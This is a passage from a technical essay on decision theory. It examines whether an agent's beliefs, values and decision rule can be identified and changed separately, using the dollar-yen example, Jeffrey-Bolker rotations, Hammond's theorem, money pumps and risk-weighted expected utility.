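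The statistician Herman Rubin stated this result in the title of a 1987 paper, which refers to "the nonseparability of utility from prior" (a prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence). Rubin's axioms are weaker than Savage's and do not separate utility from the prior. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, applies the same argument to Savage's own theorem. He multiplies the probability of each state by any positive factor, rescales so that the total is 1, and divides the utilities in that state by the same factor. Infinitely many probability functions therefore fit the preferences, as long as they agree on which states are impossible.

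Savage gets a single set of probabilities by assuming that the same prize has the same utility in every state. Karni calls this assumption a convention, because no choice could refute it. Even if someone has probabilities in their head and satisfies all of Savage's axioms, we could not test whether those probabilities match the ones his theorem assigns them.

### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example with two equally natural conventions. An agent is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100 yen (state 1), 125 yen (state 2) or 150 yen (state 3) tomorrow. The amounts are small enough that utility rises in proportion to money.

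The agent is indifferent between getting $1 only in state 1, only in state 2 and only in state 3. An American observer, who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, concludes that the states are equally likely. A Japanese observer sees the same preferences as indifference between 100 yen in state 1, 125 yen in state 2 and 150 yen in state 3. If a yen is worth the same in every state, the agent must think that state 1 is the likeliest, because it accepts the smallest prize there. The probabilities must satisfy

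q_1 × 100 = q_2 × 125 = q_3 × 150

and add up to 1, which gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Probability if dollars are constant in value | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Probability if yen are constant in value | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

Both observers predict every choice correctly, but they disagree about whether the agent thinks one state is more likely than another. So in this case, the agent's preferences do not determine how it ranks the states by likelihood, let alone the probabilities it assigns to them.

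Savage's axioms cannot settle the dispute. They hold if we consider only dollar prizes or only yen prizes. If we consider both together, the agent prefers 125 yen to $1 in state 1 but $1 to 125 yen in state 3. This violates Savage's requirement that prizes keep the same order in every state, so his theorem no longer applies.

Betting odds don't identify the agent's probabilities either. A ticket pays $10 in state 1, where $10 is worth 1,000 yen. The agent would pay $3.33 for it, a third of the prize, or 405 yen, about 41% of the prize. Both prices are consistent with the laws of probability, and nobody could exploit the agent by combining bets in one currency.

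The two descriptions are equivalent only for an agent that maximises expected utility. Compare $1 for certain with 125 yen for certain:

| Utility counted in | Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Dollars | 125 yen | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 | **1.03** | 0.83 |
| Yen | $1 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 121.6 | 100 |
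| Yen | 125 yen | 125 | 125 | 125 | **125** | **125** |

Expected utility favours the yen in both descriptions. Maximin favours the dollar if we count utility in dollars, and the yen if we count it in yen. Minimax regret favours the yen if we count in dollars, because the largest regret is 0.25 for the dollar and 0.17 for the yen. If we count in yen, the largest regret is 25 for both acts, so they tie.

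Maximin compares utilities across states without using probabilities, so it depends on whether a dollar in state 1 is worth more than a dollar in state 3. Expected utility uses only the product of probability and utility in each state, so it works even if that question has no answer. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2011) examines a similar problem in statistics, where the currency in which people pay for their losses can affect how decisions rank.

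This makes it hard to change the rule and keep the models. Suppose an engineer infers an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, assuming it maximises expected utility, and then tells it to use maximin with the same utilities. The instruction is ambiguous until the engineer chooses a currency, and the agent's choices give no reason to prefer either one. A realist can reply that one of the two descriptions may still be true. If so, the agent's choices under maximin would depend on a fact about its values that its earlier choices did not reveal.

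### Values that already contain beliefs

Savage's theory starts from outcomes that people can value without considering how likely anything is. One of his examples is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that the value of a swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and that the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory with no outcomes of this kind, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Probabilities and values both belong to propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends". If A and B cannot both be true, then

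V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose swimming and getting cramp has a probability of 0.02 and a value of −50, while swimming without cramp has a probability of 0.18 and a value of 10. The value of swimming is then (−1 + 1.8)/0.2 = 4. Bolker assumed that we can always split a proposition further in this way, so we never reach one whose value is independent of belief.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, takes this to mean that an agent can have expected values without an underlying utility function. For example, an agent might get 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A program calculating the utility of a complete history would search for the day of the press, and if the agent never pressed the button, the program would search forever. But an agent whose probability of ever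 pressing is p can value its situation at 20p − 10 and revise p as the days go by. A critic whose review appears with the essay doubts that we need to allow for utility functions that no program can calculate. Even so, the example shows that the value model need not be a separate component that could be used with other beliefs.

Some economists think that governments should respect what citizens want but not necessarily what they believe, since citizens can be wrong about the facts. A government would then combine people's preferences about outcomes with its own probabilities. Broome points out that if every preference depends on beliefs, the government has no belief-free preferences to use. He considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete descriptions of possible worlds might still count as outcomes.

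### Rotating probability into value

Jeffrey's theory also leaves the numbers less certain than Savage's does. Bolker proved that two pairs of probability and value functions represent the same preferences exactly when constants a, b, c and d exist such that, for every proposition,

P′ = P × (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

where ad − bc is positive, cV + d is always positive, and the new probability of a certainty is 1. If c is zero, this is just the usual freedom to choose a zero and unit for value. If c is not zero, the probabilities change too.

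A fan might give their team a probability of 1/2 of winning, and value a win at 1 and a loss at −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, winning now has a probability of 0.75 and a value of 0.67, and losing has a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2. We can therefore describe the same preferences as those of someone who thinks both results are equally likely, or as those of an optimist who would be only mildly pleased to win and very upset to lose.

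This change affects the order of the fan's beliefs as well as the numbers, because winning and losing are no longer equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, any change in the probabilities must also change the order in Jeffrey's theory, because two probability functions that order all the propositions in its infinite set the same way must be identical.

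Demski, building on an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, pictures the change as a rotation. Draw each proposition as an arrow with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q = P × V. To find the arrow for "A or B" when A and B are incompatible, we add the two arrows. The value of a proposition is the slope of its arrow, Q/P. If we turn all the arrows anticlockwise by the same angle θ, the coordinates become

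P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

The steeper of two arrows stays the steeper, as long as no arrow turns past the vertical. So the preferences don't change, even though some of what counted as value now counts as probability.

Demski's example is a traveller at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely and hasn't decided which way to go, so each combination of world and path has a probability of 0.25. The last two columns give the results of a 30-degree rotation, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

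| Proposition | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |

The value of going left rises from 0.25 to 0.97 and that of going right from −0.25 to 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the new beliefs are strange, because the traveller now takes going left as evidence of being in Right World, with a probability of about 75%, and going right as evidence of being in Left World, with a probability of about 69%. The chance of reaching the golden city has fallen, and the city's value has risen to compensate.

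We can rotate the arrows only so far. Turning them by 60 degrees would take the golden city's arrow past the vertical and give the city a negative probability. If values have no upper or lower limit, some arrows are arbitrarily close to vertical in each direction, so no rotation is possible and, as Broome notes, the probabilities are unique. But if values are unlimited in only one direction, we can always rewrite them as limited. Whether an agent's values have an upper limit can therefore depend solely on how we describe the agent.

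Savage's theory determines probabilities and utilities more precisely than Jeffrey's because it uses more preferences. It requires preferences between acts that attach any prize to any state, such as fine weather if a coin lands heads. A coin can't control the weather, and Jeffrey thought a great advantage of his own theory was that it uses only gambles the person could believe in. Someone who defends unique probabilities by citing Savage's theory therefore has to accept preferences about impossible gambles as evidence.

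### Finding a prize that is constant in value

The simplest reply to the dollar and yen example is to use prizes that are worth the same in every state, perhaps a week's groceries if neither currency qualifies. This works if we know that the groceries have constant value, but we can't learn this from choices between acts. The assumption of constant value is also often false. Money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill, which matters when an economist studies health insurance.

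Like Meacham and Weisberg, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the numbers in Savage's theorem might not be a person's real beliefs and desires. But it recommends inference to the best explanation, and suggests that the best explanation of preferences that fit expected utility is that the person has those beliefs and desires. This seems a good reason to prefer ordinary probabilities to Zynda's, but it doesn't help with dollars and yen, where both explanations are equally simple.

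An older proposal by Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind is to also ask the agent what it would choose if the states had probabilities that we specify. Suppose the exchange rate will come from a lottery in which the three states have chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent adopts these chances as its beliefs. If dollars are constant in value, $1 is worth 1 and 125 yen is worth about 1.01, so the agent should take the yen. If yen are constant, $1 is worth 127.5 and 125 yen is worth 125, so it should take the dollar. The two descriptions imply the same choices under the agent's present beliefs, but not under these new ones.

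This supports Elliott's claim that the two descriptions represent different psychologies. Elliott thinks that if beliefs and utilities are independent causes of preference, it must be possible to combine one person's beliefs with another's utilities. A mere change of notation preserves the preferences that result from every such combination. Zynda's rewriting passes this test, because we can convert anyone's probabilities to 9p + 1 without changing their utilities. The rewriting for dollars and yen fails, because the new utilities contain p_i / q_i and so depend on the old beliefs.

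A constructivist could object that answers to hypothetical questions are not choices. Karni's 2008 theory meets this objection by using a richer set of actual choices. The agent chooses an action, such as a diet, and a bet on its effects, such as an insurance policy that pays out after a heart attack. The agent can also make both choices depend on a signal, such as the result of a blood test.

If an insurance policy left the agent equally well off with or without a heart attack, the agent would judge the diet only by how unpleasant it is, and the blood test would make no difference. Under a less generous policy, a bad test result would make the diet more attractive. Karni can therefore identify the constant-utility bet from the pattern of choices, and with it a unique set of probabilities.

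Karni also explains why an insurer should care which description is true. An insurer with the wrong description may predict a customer's present choices perfectly. But when new information requires a different policy, the insurer may offer one that the customer accepts but that gives them the wrong incentives. This is a convincing reason to think that the split between belief and value is more than a convention. However, Karni's method assumes that the customer maximises expected utility. It shows that people who follow that rule can have identifiable beliefs and values, but it doesn't show that we could identify them without knowing the rule.

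### Starting with belief

We could also fix the probabilities before considering preferences. DeGroot's comparisons of likelihood and Cox's conditions on consistent belief involve no prizes, so changing the utilities cannot affect them. If the agent judges the three exchange rates equally likely, dollars have constant value. Dividing each product p_i U_i by the known p_i then gives the utilities.

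Jeffrey's theory needs very little help of this kind. Suppose the traveller judges that the path they take is independent of which world they are in. This is true in the original table and false after any rotation, so this single judgement about belief is enough to fix all the probabilities.

The constructivist will ask what makes this a judgement about belief. On one interpretation, which Demski finds more natural given the rotation, probabilities measure how much an agent cares about what happens in different worlds. An agent who says that two worlds are "equally likely" might then mean that it cares about them equally. But we can also check what people say about likelihood against what they have seen. If the traveller reads a reliable signpost, we expect their probabilities to change and their liking for golden cities to stay the same, a difference we could not see from their preferences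 at a single moment.

The paper *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes the problem of measuring degrees of belief and desire from the problem of justifying what decision theory says about them. If Ramsey was trying to measure something, his reliance on expected utility is no more suspicious than a thermometer's reliance on the expansion of mercury. We know that temperature does not exist only relative to mercury partly because thermometers that work in other ways give the same readings. People's judgements of likelihood could provide a similar check on probabilities inferred from their bets. Utility has fewer independent measures, so the view that these quantities exist only relative to a rule is more plausible for utilities than for probabilities.

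### Whether the rotation is only a trick

Some readers think Demski's example is only a mathematical trick. We can write any set of scores as one number divided by another and call the bottom number "probability", but calling it that does not make it a belief. Nobody looking at the rotated table would guess that the traveller thinks turning left leads to Right World.

The charge is fair if the rotation is meant to show that the traveller has no definite beliefs. The rotation shows only that the traveller's preferences over propositions do not reveal those beliefs. Constructivism follows only if a person's beliefs consist of nothing but such preferences, and the rotation gives no reason to accept that.

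But calling it a trick does not help an observer who knows only the agent's preferences. In the traveller's case, we can quickly use common sense to decide which table to believe. In the exchange-rate case, both sets of probabilities are reasonable, and an observer who picks the wrong one will make no mistakes until the agent's beliefs or decision rule change.

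## The view that the parts can be written separately but must fit together

A third view is that an agent can have definite beliefs and values, and any decision rule can in principle use them, but some combinations of rule, beliefs and values serve the agent badly when it has to choose more than once. The agent may abandon its own plans, pay for things it could have had for free, or avoid free information.

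A rule such as expected utility scores options at a single moment. A full theory of choice has to answer three questions:

- How good is a gamble, given the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes? Expected utility and maximin are two answers.
- What should one suppose when considering an act? Evidential, causal and functional decision theory disagree about which other facts to treat as changing along with the act.
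- How should earlier and later choices relate? A naive agent decides afresh at every step and doesn't foresee that it might change its mind. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out the plan it chose at the start, even if it would now prefer something else.

Most known theorems show that a particular answer to the first question causes a particular problem when combined with a particular answer to the third.

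### A plan that does not last

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts with a gamble's lowest utility, then adds the increase from each utility level to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the higher level. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and gives an 80% chance of an improvement a weight of only 0.64.

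Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² has a 75% chance of getting a utility of 20. Otherwise it must choose between 10 for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of 14 and a 20% chance of 0. The agent can score both plans in advance and score the two options again if it reaches the choice.

| | Take the sure 10 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 10 + 0.75² × 10 = 15.63 | 0.95² × 14 + 0.75² × 6 = **16.01** |
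| At the choice | **10** | 0.8² × 14 = 8.96 |

The agent prefers in advance the plan to gamble, but if it reaches the choice, it prefers the sure 10. The only change in its beliefs and utilities is that it now knows it has missed the 20. Decision theorists call this a violation of dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent still prefer the plan it made in advance when the time comes to choose.

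The reversal happens because the weight of an outcome depends on the whole gamble. When the agent chooses, the outcome of 0 has a probability of 20% but a weight of 36%. In the full plan, the outcomes of 14 and 0 have weights of 0.34 and 0.0975, so 0 has only 22% of their combined weight. If the outcome with a 75% chance were 0 instead of 20, there would be no reversal. The plan to take the sure 10 would score 0.63 and the other plan 0.56, so the agent would plan to take the sure 10 and then do so. The agent's earlier preference therefore depends on a prize that it can no longer win when it chooses.

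This cannot happen with expected utility, because an average of averages is itself an average:

EU(plan) = sum over all branches i of P(i) × EU(what the agent does in branch i)

The gamble in the example has an expected utility of 11.2, which is 1.2 more than the sure 10. The choice comes up a quarter of the time, so planning to gamble raises the plan's expected utility by a quarter of 1.2, or 0.3 (from 17.5 to 17.8). Improving what the agent does in one branch improves the whole plan, whatever the other branches contain. This assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way and keeps the same utilities, and that its plan doesn't affect which branch it ends up in.

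Even with such reversals, the rule can be changed while the models stay fixed, which is sense 1 of separability. The reversals also give an observer evidence for recovering the parts from choices (sense 2), since no set of fixed utilities would make an expected utility maximiser plan to gamble and then take the sure 10. But most of the argument about reversals concerns sense 4, whether what rationality requires of one part constrains the others.

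### Hammond's theorem

Hammond's proof, which turns such reversals into an argument for expected utility, uses decision trees. These contain points where the agent chooses and points where chance decides, and every path through them ends in a consequence. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives a version in which all the chances are known and above zero. It has three main premises:

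- **Unrestricted domain.** The agent has a way of choosing in every finite tree that one can build from the consequences.
- **Consistency.** The agent chooses the same way at a given point whether that point belongs to a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the agent's choices lead to the same lotteries in both.

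From these premises, Hammond proves that the agent's choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies the independence axiom. For lotteries p, q and m, and any probability α above zero, the axiom requires that

p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)m is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)m

The agent with r(p) = p² violates independence. It prefers the sure 10 to the gamble, but reverses this preference when each is mixed with a 75% chance of 20.

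The three premises do not quite imply expected utility, because they also allow an agent to rank lotteries by the chance of the best consequence and consider the chance of the second best only to break ties. Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth premise, continuity, which roughly means that if a choice is acceptable as the probabilities approach some limit, it is also acceptable at the limit. Together the four premises imply that the agent maximises expected utility.

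In this example, which premise a cautious agent has to reject depends on whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Two decision trees make the same two lotteries available, but the agent must commit itself at the start of the first tree, while in the second it chooses only after missing the 20. A naive or sophisticated agent gambles in the first tree and takes the sure 10 in the second, so it violates consequentialism. A resolute agent gambles in both trees but would take the sure 10 if it faced the second tree's choice on its own, so it violates consistency.

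Hammond considers consistency "almost tautological", since an agent that has reached a point in a decision tree faces only the rest of it. He defends consequentialism by allowing anything that matters to count as a consequence, including whether one has kept a resolution. This makes the premise easier to accept, but it also rules out less. If "10 after breaking a promise to oneself" is a different consequence from "10", the resolute agent no longer has to violate either consistency or consequentialism. Requiring coherence then restricts the decision rule only if something else restricts what can go into the value model.

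*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) extends the result to trees in which some events have no given probabilities. An agent can avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every tree exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have different results only when some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it occurs. Hammond points out that this excludes agents who replace a single probability with a range.

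If we accept Hammond's premises, the answer for sense 4 is uneven, because the premises severely restrict the rule but let the agent have almost any utilities and any probabilities above zero.

### Paying for what was free

Someone might not mind changing their plans. Money-pump arguments try to show that people who do so can lose out by their own standards.

Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² is sophisticated. It predicts that it will take the sure 10 if it reaches the choice, so it values its situation at 15.63. A stranger offers to bind it to the gamble for a fee of 0.3, payable whatever happens. That option is worth 16.01 − 0.3 = 15.71, so the agent pays. But if it had refused the offer and then taken the gamble, it would have been 0.3 better off in every outcome.

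Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each axiom of expected utility with arguments of this kind. The case for independence starts from someone whose preference between two prospects reverses when both are mixed with the same third prospect. It concludes that a series of offers could leave this person with a worse version of something they could have kept by turning everything down. The argument needs several further premises:

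- The person knows the whole decision problem and reasons backwards from its last choice.
- A small enough fee doesn't change which prospect they prefer.
- Whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the person can still reach. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- It is irrational to end up with a worse version of what one could have had by walking away from every offer.
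- If a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

The last premise is a reply to people who say they will never meet such a stranger. It is also one of the more disputable premises, because a tool that fails in one rare situation may still be the best overall. Gustafsson adds in another paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, that independence comes in several versions and that defending them requires different assumptions.

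Decision-Tree Separability matters most to the agent in the example. The same risk function does no harm here to a resolute agent, which keeps its plan to gamble and has no reason to pay anyone to bind it. The stranger can exploit r(p) = p² when it is combined with sophisticated planning, but not on its own.

### When free information is unwelcome

An agent's rule also affects whether it should want to learn more before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence first:

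sum over all messages m of P(m) × (best EU given m) ≥ best EU without looking

The agent could ignore the message and act as it would have anyway, which gives the right-hand side. Changing its act in response to a message can only improve on this. In the earlier table of acts A, B and C, choosing A without learning the state is worth 9.0. An agent that first learned the state would choose A in state 1 and C in state 2, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

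Good's proof assumes that exactly one of a fixed list of messages will be true, that looking changes nothing relevant, and that every act is still available afterwards. It also assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way.

The economist Peter Wakker proved a converse in 1988. If someone's preferences are complete, transitive and suitably continuous but violate independence, and they cannot commit to a plan, there is a situation in which they would prefer not to receive free information. For example, if the cautious agent chooses between the sure 10 and the gamble before it finds out whether it has won the 20, it picks the gamble and values its position at 16.01. If it finds out first, it will take the sure 10 when it misses the 20, so it values its position in advance at only 15.63 and would rather not know. If it could bind itself to gamble whatever it learned, finding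 out first would do no harm.

This affects sense 3 of separability, whether a model built without knowledge of the rule can serve any rule. A forecaster who does not know a client's utilities can be confident that the client will welcome a more informative forecast if the client maximises expected utility, but a client who follows another rule may have reason to refuse it.

### Two repairs for sets of probabilities

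Agents who use a set of probability distributions have similar problems, and economists have proposed two ways to fix them. Both show that the choice of decision rule can affect what the agent is allowed to believe.

Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent's set might contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. Suppose the agent uses maxmin expected utility to choose between a ticket that yields 10 on red or yellow and one that yields 10 on black or yellow. Before the draw, the chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. If someone then draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 (if the urn has no yellow balls) and 1 (if it has no black ones), and the chance of black is between 0 and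 2/3.

| Ticket | Lowest expected utility before the draw | After learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 3.33 | **3.33** |
| Black or yellow | **6.67** | 0 |

The agent's preference reverses. If the agent had instead learned that the ball was yellow, it would have been indifferent, because the two tickets would have been equally good. So the agent knows in advance that it will stop preferring the black ticket, whatever it learns.

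Epstein and Schneider require the set of beliefs to be rectangular, which means that if it allows a range of chances for each message and a range of chances for each colour given a message, it must contain every combination of the two. In the urn, the chance of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". A set with every combination therefore allows red to have any probability from 1/9 to 1. The black ticket is then worth 0 and the red ticket 3.33 even before the draw, so the agent plans to take the red ticket and never changes its mind. But it can no longer believe that exactly a third of the balls are red, even though it knew this from the start.

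Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the agent's original beliefs but change how it updates them. The distributions an agent keeps after a message can depend on the choice it faces and the plan it made. On hearing "not yellow", the agent with the two tickets could keep only the distributions on which at least 30 balls are black. The chance of black is then at least 1/2, so the black ticket is worth 5 and the red one still 3.33, and the agent sticks to its plan. If yellow had paid nothing on either ticket, the agent would have planned to take the red ticket, and it could have kept all the distributions and still followed that plan. The agent may therefore draw different conclusions about the balls from the same message, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid.

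Both repairs are relevant to sense 4, and the second is also relevant to sense 3. To update this agent's beliefs, a forecaster would have to know its available options and its utilities, and so could no longer build the probability model independently of the value model.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, give a simple argument that applies to many other rules. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each. An agent is averse to ambiguity if it would rather bet on the known urn than on the unknown one, whether the bet is on red or on black. Suppose the agent then learns whether the two balls match in colour.

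If they match, both bets on red win or lose together, as do both bets on black, so the agent should be indifferent within each pair. If they don't match, a bet on red from the known urn is as good as a bet on black from the unknown urn, and vice versa. If the agent, on learning this, likes "red, unknown" at least as much as "red, known", its original preference for "red, known" over "red, unknown" disappears whatever it learns. If it instead prefers "red, known", it must also prefer "black, unknown" to "black, known", because "black, unknown" is now equivalent to "red, known" and "black, known" to "red, unknown". Its original preference for "black, known" over "black, unknown" then disappears whatever it learns.

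Elga and Gustafsson then show that an agent that foresees such a reversal is vulnerable to a money pump. They assume that its preferences are complete and transitive before and after learning, and that the outcomes it has ruled out no longer affect its comparisons. They don't assume that it uses probabilities of any kind, or that it would expect to choose rationally after choosing irrationally.

Their result also shows the limits of Epstein and Schneider's repair, which works for only one schedule of messages. An ambiguity-averse agent whose beliefs are rectangular for that schedule would still face a reversal if someone offered it a different message. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent avoids the reversal by rejecting the assumption that payoffs on ruled-out outcomes are irrelevant. What yellow would have paid still affects its comparison of red and black. Elga and Gustafsson find that assumption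 compelling however ambiguous the evidence is. If we know that the winning number in a lottery was 5 or 18, it seems pointless to ask what our tickets would have paid on the other numbers.

### Carrying out the plan anyway

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can choose the best plan at the start and then rationally carry it out. This approach, called resolute choice, does not change the agent's decision rule, its beliefs or how it updates them. If the agent chooses among complete plans and never picks one that is worse than another in every outcome, no series of offers it foresaw can guarantee that it ends up worse off than if it had refused them all.

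It is hard to explain why the agent should follow the plan when the time comes. The cautious agent has missed the 20, and by its own rule the sure 10 is now worth more than the gamble. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines several explanations. One is that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it, but people plainly can depart from their plans. Another is that the agent cares about sticking to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that having decided to do something is no reason to do it if the reasons for the decision no longer apply.

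The economist Mark Machina thought this kind of reply begs the question. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. The coin favours the daughter. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses, and most people think she is right. The son's chance has passed, but it still affects how she values the remaining options. People who value gambles as wholes say the same about risk. A plan with a 75% chance of 20 may be safe enough overall to justify a gamble in the other 25% of cases, and missing the 20 doesn't show that the plan was wrong.

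A defender of expected utility can redescribe the mother's case by counting "the treat after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "the treat without one". This seems natural for fairness but less so for the cautious agent, because it is hard to say why a utility of 14 would be better when one might have won 20 instead. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that risk-weighted maximisers are rational and that expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences.

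The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that Buchak's risk function must be r(p) = p, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone losing money. His Single Choice Principle says that if an agent will face only one real choice, the same options must be rational when the agent plans and when it arrives at the choice. The cautious agent has only one real choice, so its reversal violates the principle. Only r(p) = p, the risk function for expected utility, never produces such a reversal.

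The principle is attractive because "What should I do if I miss the 20?" and "I have missed the 20, so what should I do?" look like the same question. People who value gambles as wholes deny this, because they take the first to be about a plan that still includes the 20 and the second to be about what is left of that plan. Their position seems coherent, but it has the drawback that the agent can no longer decide using only its current options and its beliefs about them. It must also remember possibilities that are no longer open. The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes a related complaint that risk-weighted maximisers lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions, though Buchak rejects it.

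For sense 4, this means that one can keep an unusual rule by adopting a particular view of how earlier and later choices relate. For example, a machine can keep r(p) = p² if it also stores its plans and is disposed to follow them.

### Choosing how to choose

A decision rule can also be tested by seeing which rule an agent would choose if it used that rule to decide. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, recommends this test partly because money pumps involve only a single sequence of choices, and a rule that performs badly there might make up for it elsewhere. Weighing a rule's good performance in some situations against its bad performance in others requires a decision rule, and the fairest one to use is the rule being tested.

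In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) imagine a client leaving instructions for a stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between two investments. Safe pays £1 million. Risky pays £5 million, or nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a 1/11 chance of happening. If the choice doesn't come up, the client gets £1 million.

Many people prefer a guaranteed £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The economist Maurice Allais described this pair of preferences in 1953. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both.

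Suppose the client has both preferences. If she would choose Risky when facing the investments herself, she still wants the broker to choose Safe. If she would choose Safe herself, we can change the example so that she gets nothing when the choice doesn't come up. Telling the broker to choose Safe then gives her an 11% chance of £1 million, and telling the broker to choose Risky gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, so she wants the broker to choose Risky. Whichever investment she would choose, there is a situation in which she wants the broker to choose the other. (If she is indifferent, adding £1 to one of the options creates the same conflict.) Pettigrew and colleagues show that every violation of independence leads to such a case.

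They call a rule self-undermining if applying it to the choice between ways of choosing would lead someone to reject every way that follows the rule. They argue that no such rule can be correct, because choosing in accordance with the true theory of rational choice cannot be irrational. Maximizing expected utility is not self-undermining as long as acts don't affect states. The expected utility of a set of instructions is an average over the decisions that might come up, so the best instructions are to choose the best act in each.

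The stockbroker's probabilities look chosen to suit the argument, and Pettigrew and colleagues admit that they have no general theorem for more ordinary uncertainty. They did run calculations for agents who face a choice between two acts with random utilities in two states. In all of the dozens of combinations of beliefs and risk functions they tried, the agent preferred a slightly different risk function to its own. In *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), Verity gives a tennis player a 1/3 chance of winning and has the risk function r(p) = p². She will be offered a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price she doesn't know yet, with every price from £0 to £10 equally likely. Once she knows the price, she will buy the bet if it is below £1.11. But before she knows the price, she would rather have a delegate who always turns down the bet than one who accepts below any cut-off.

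Maxmin expected utility can fail in the same way. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices an agent will face about a ball from Ellsberg's urn:

- £10 if the ball is red, or £1 plus another £10 if it is black
- £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or £1 plus another £10 if it is red or yellow

In the first choice, the agent takes the bet on red (3.33 against 1), and in the second it takes the bet on black or yellow (6.67 against 4.33). Before the toss, instructions to make these choices are worth 5. Instructions to make the opposite choices are worth exactly 6, however many balls are black, because the uncertainty about black in one choice cancels the uncertainty in the other.

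A defender could say that the rule applies only to ordinary decisions, not to decisions about how to decide. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the client's instructions have the same outcomes and probabilities as an ordinary gamble, so a rule that treated them differently would have to depend on more than probabilities and utilities. A defender could instead change how the client updates her beliefs when she learns which decision she faces, so that she prefers what she would have told the broker to do. Pettigrew and colleagues call this "a significant bullet to bite", since learning which decision she faces gives her no evidence about whether the company will go bust. Or the client could be resolute and follow the instructions she would have written.

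This test adds to sense 1 that the rule can change while the beliefs and values stay fixed, and that an agent expecting certain decisions may itself want to change the rule.

A rule can pass this test and still lead to choices that are certain to pay less than the alternatives. Suppose someone who follows maximin is offered two choices, first between 1 for sure and a bet that pays 3 only if it rains, then between 1 for sure and a bet that pays 3 only if it doesn't. They take the sure 1 both times and end up with 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 in any weather. Yet Pettigrew lists maximin among the rules that can recommend themselves, so this person may be happy to let any other follower of maximin choose for them.

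## Whether a rule's attitude to risk can be rewritten as values or probabilities

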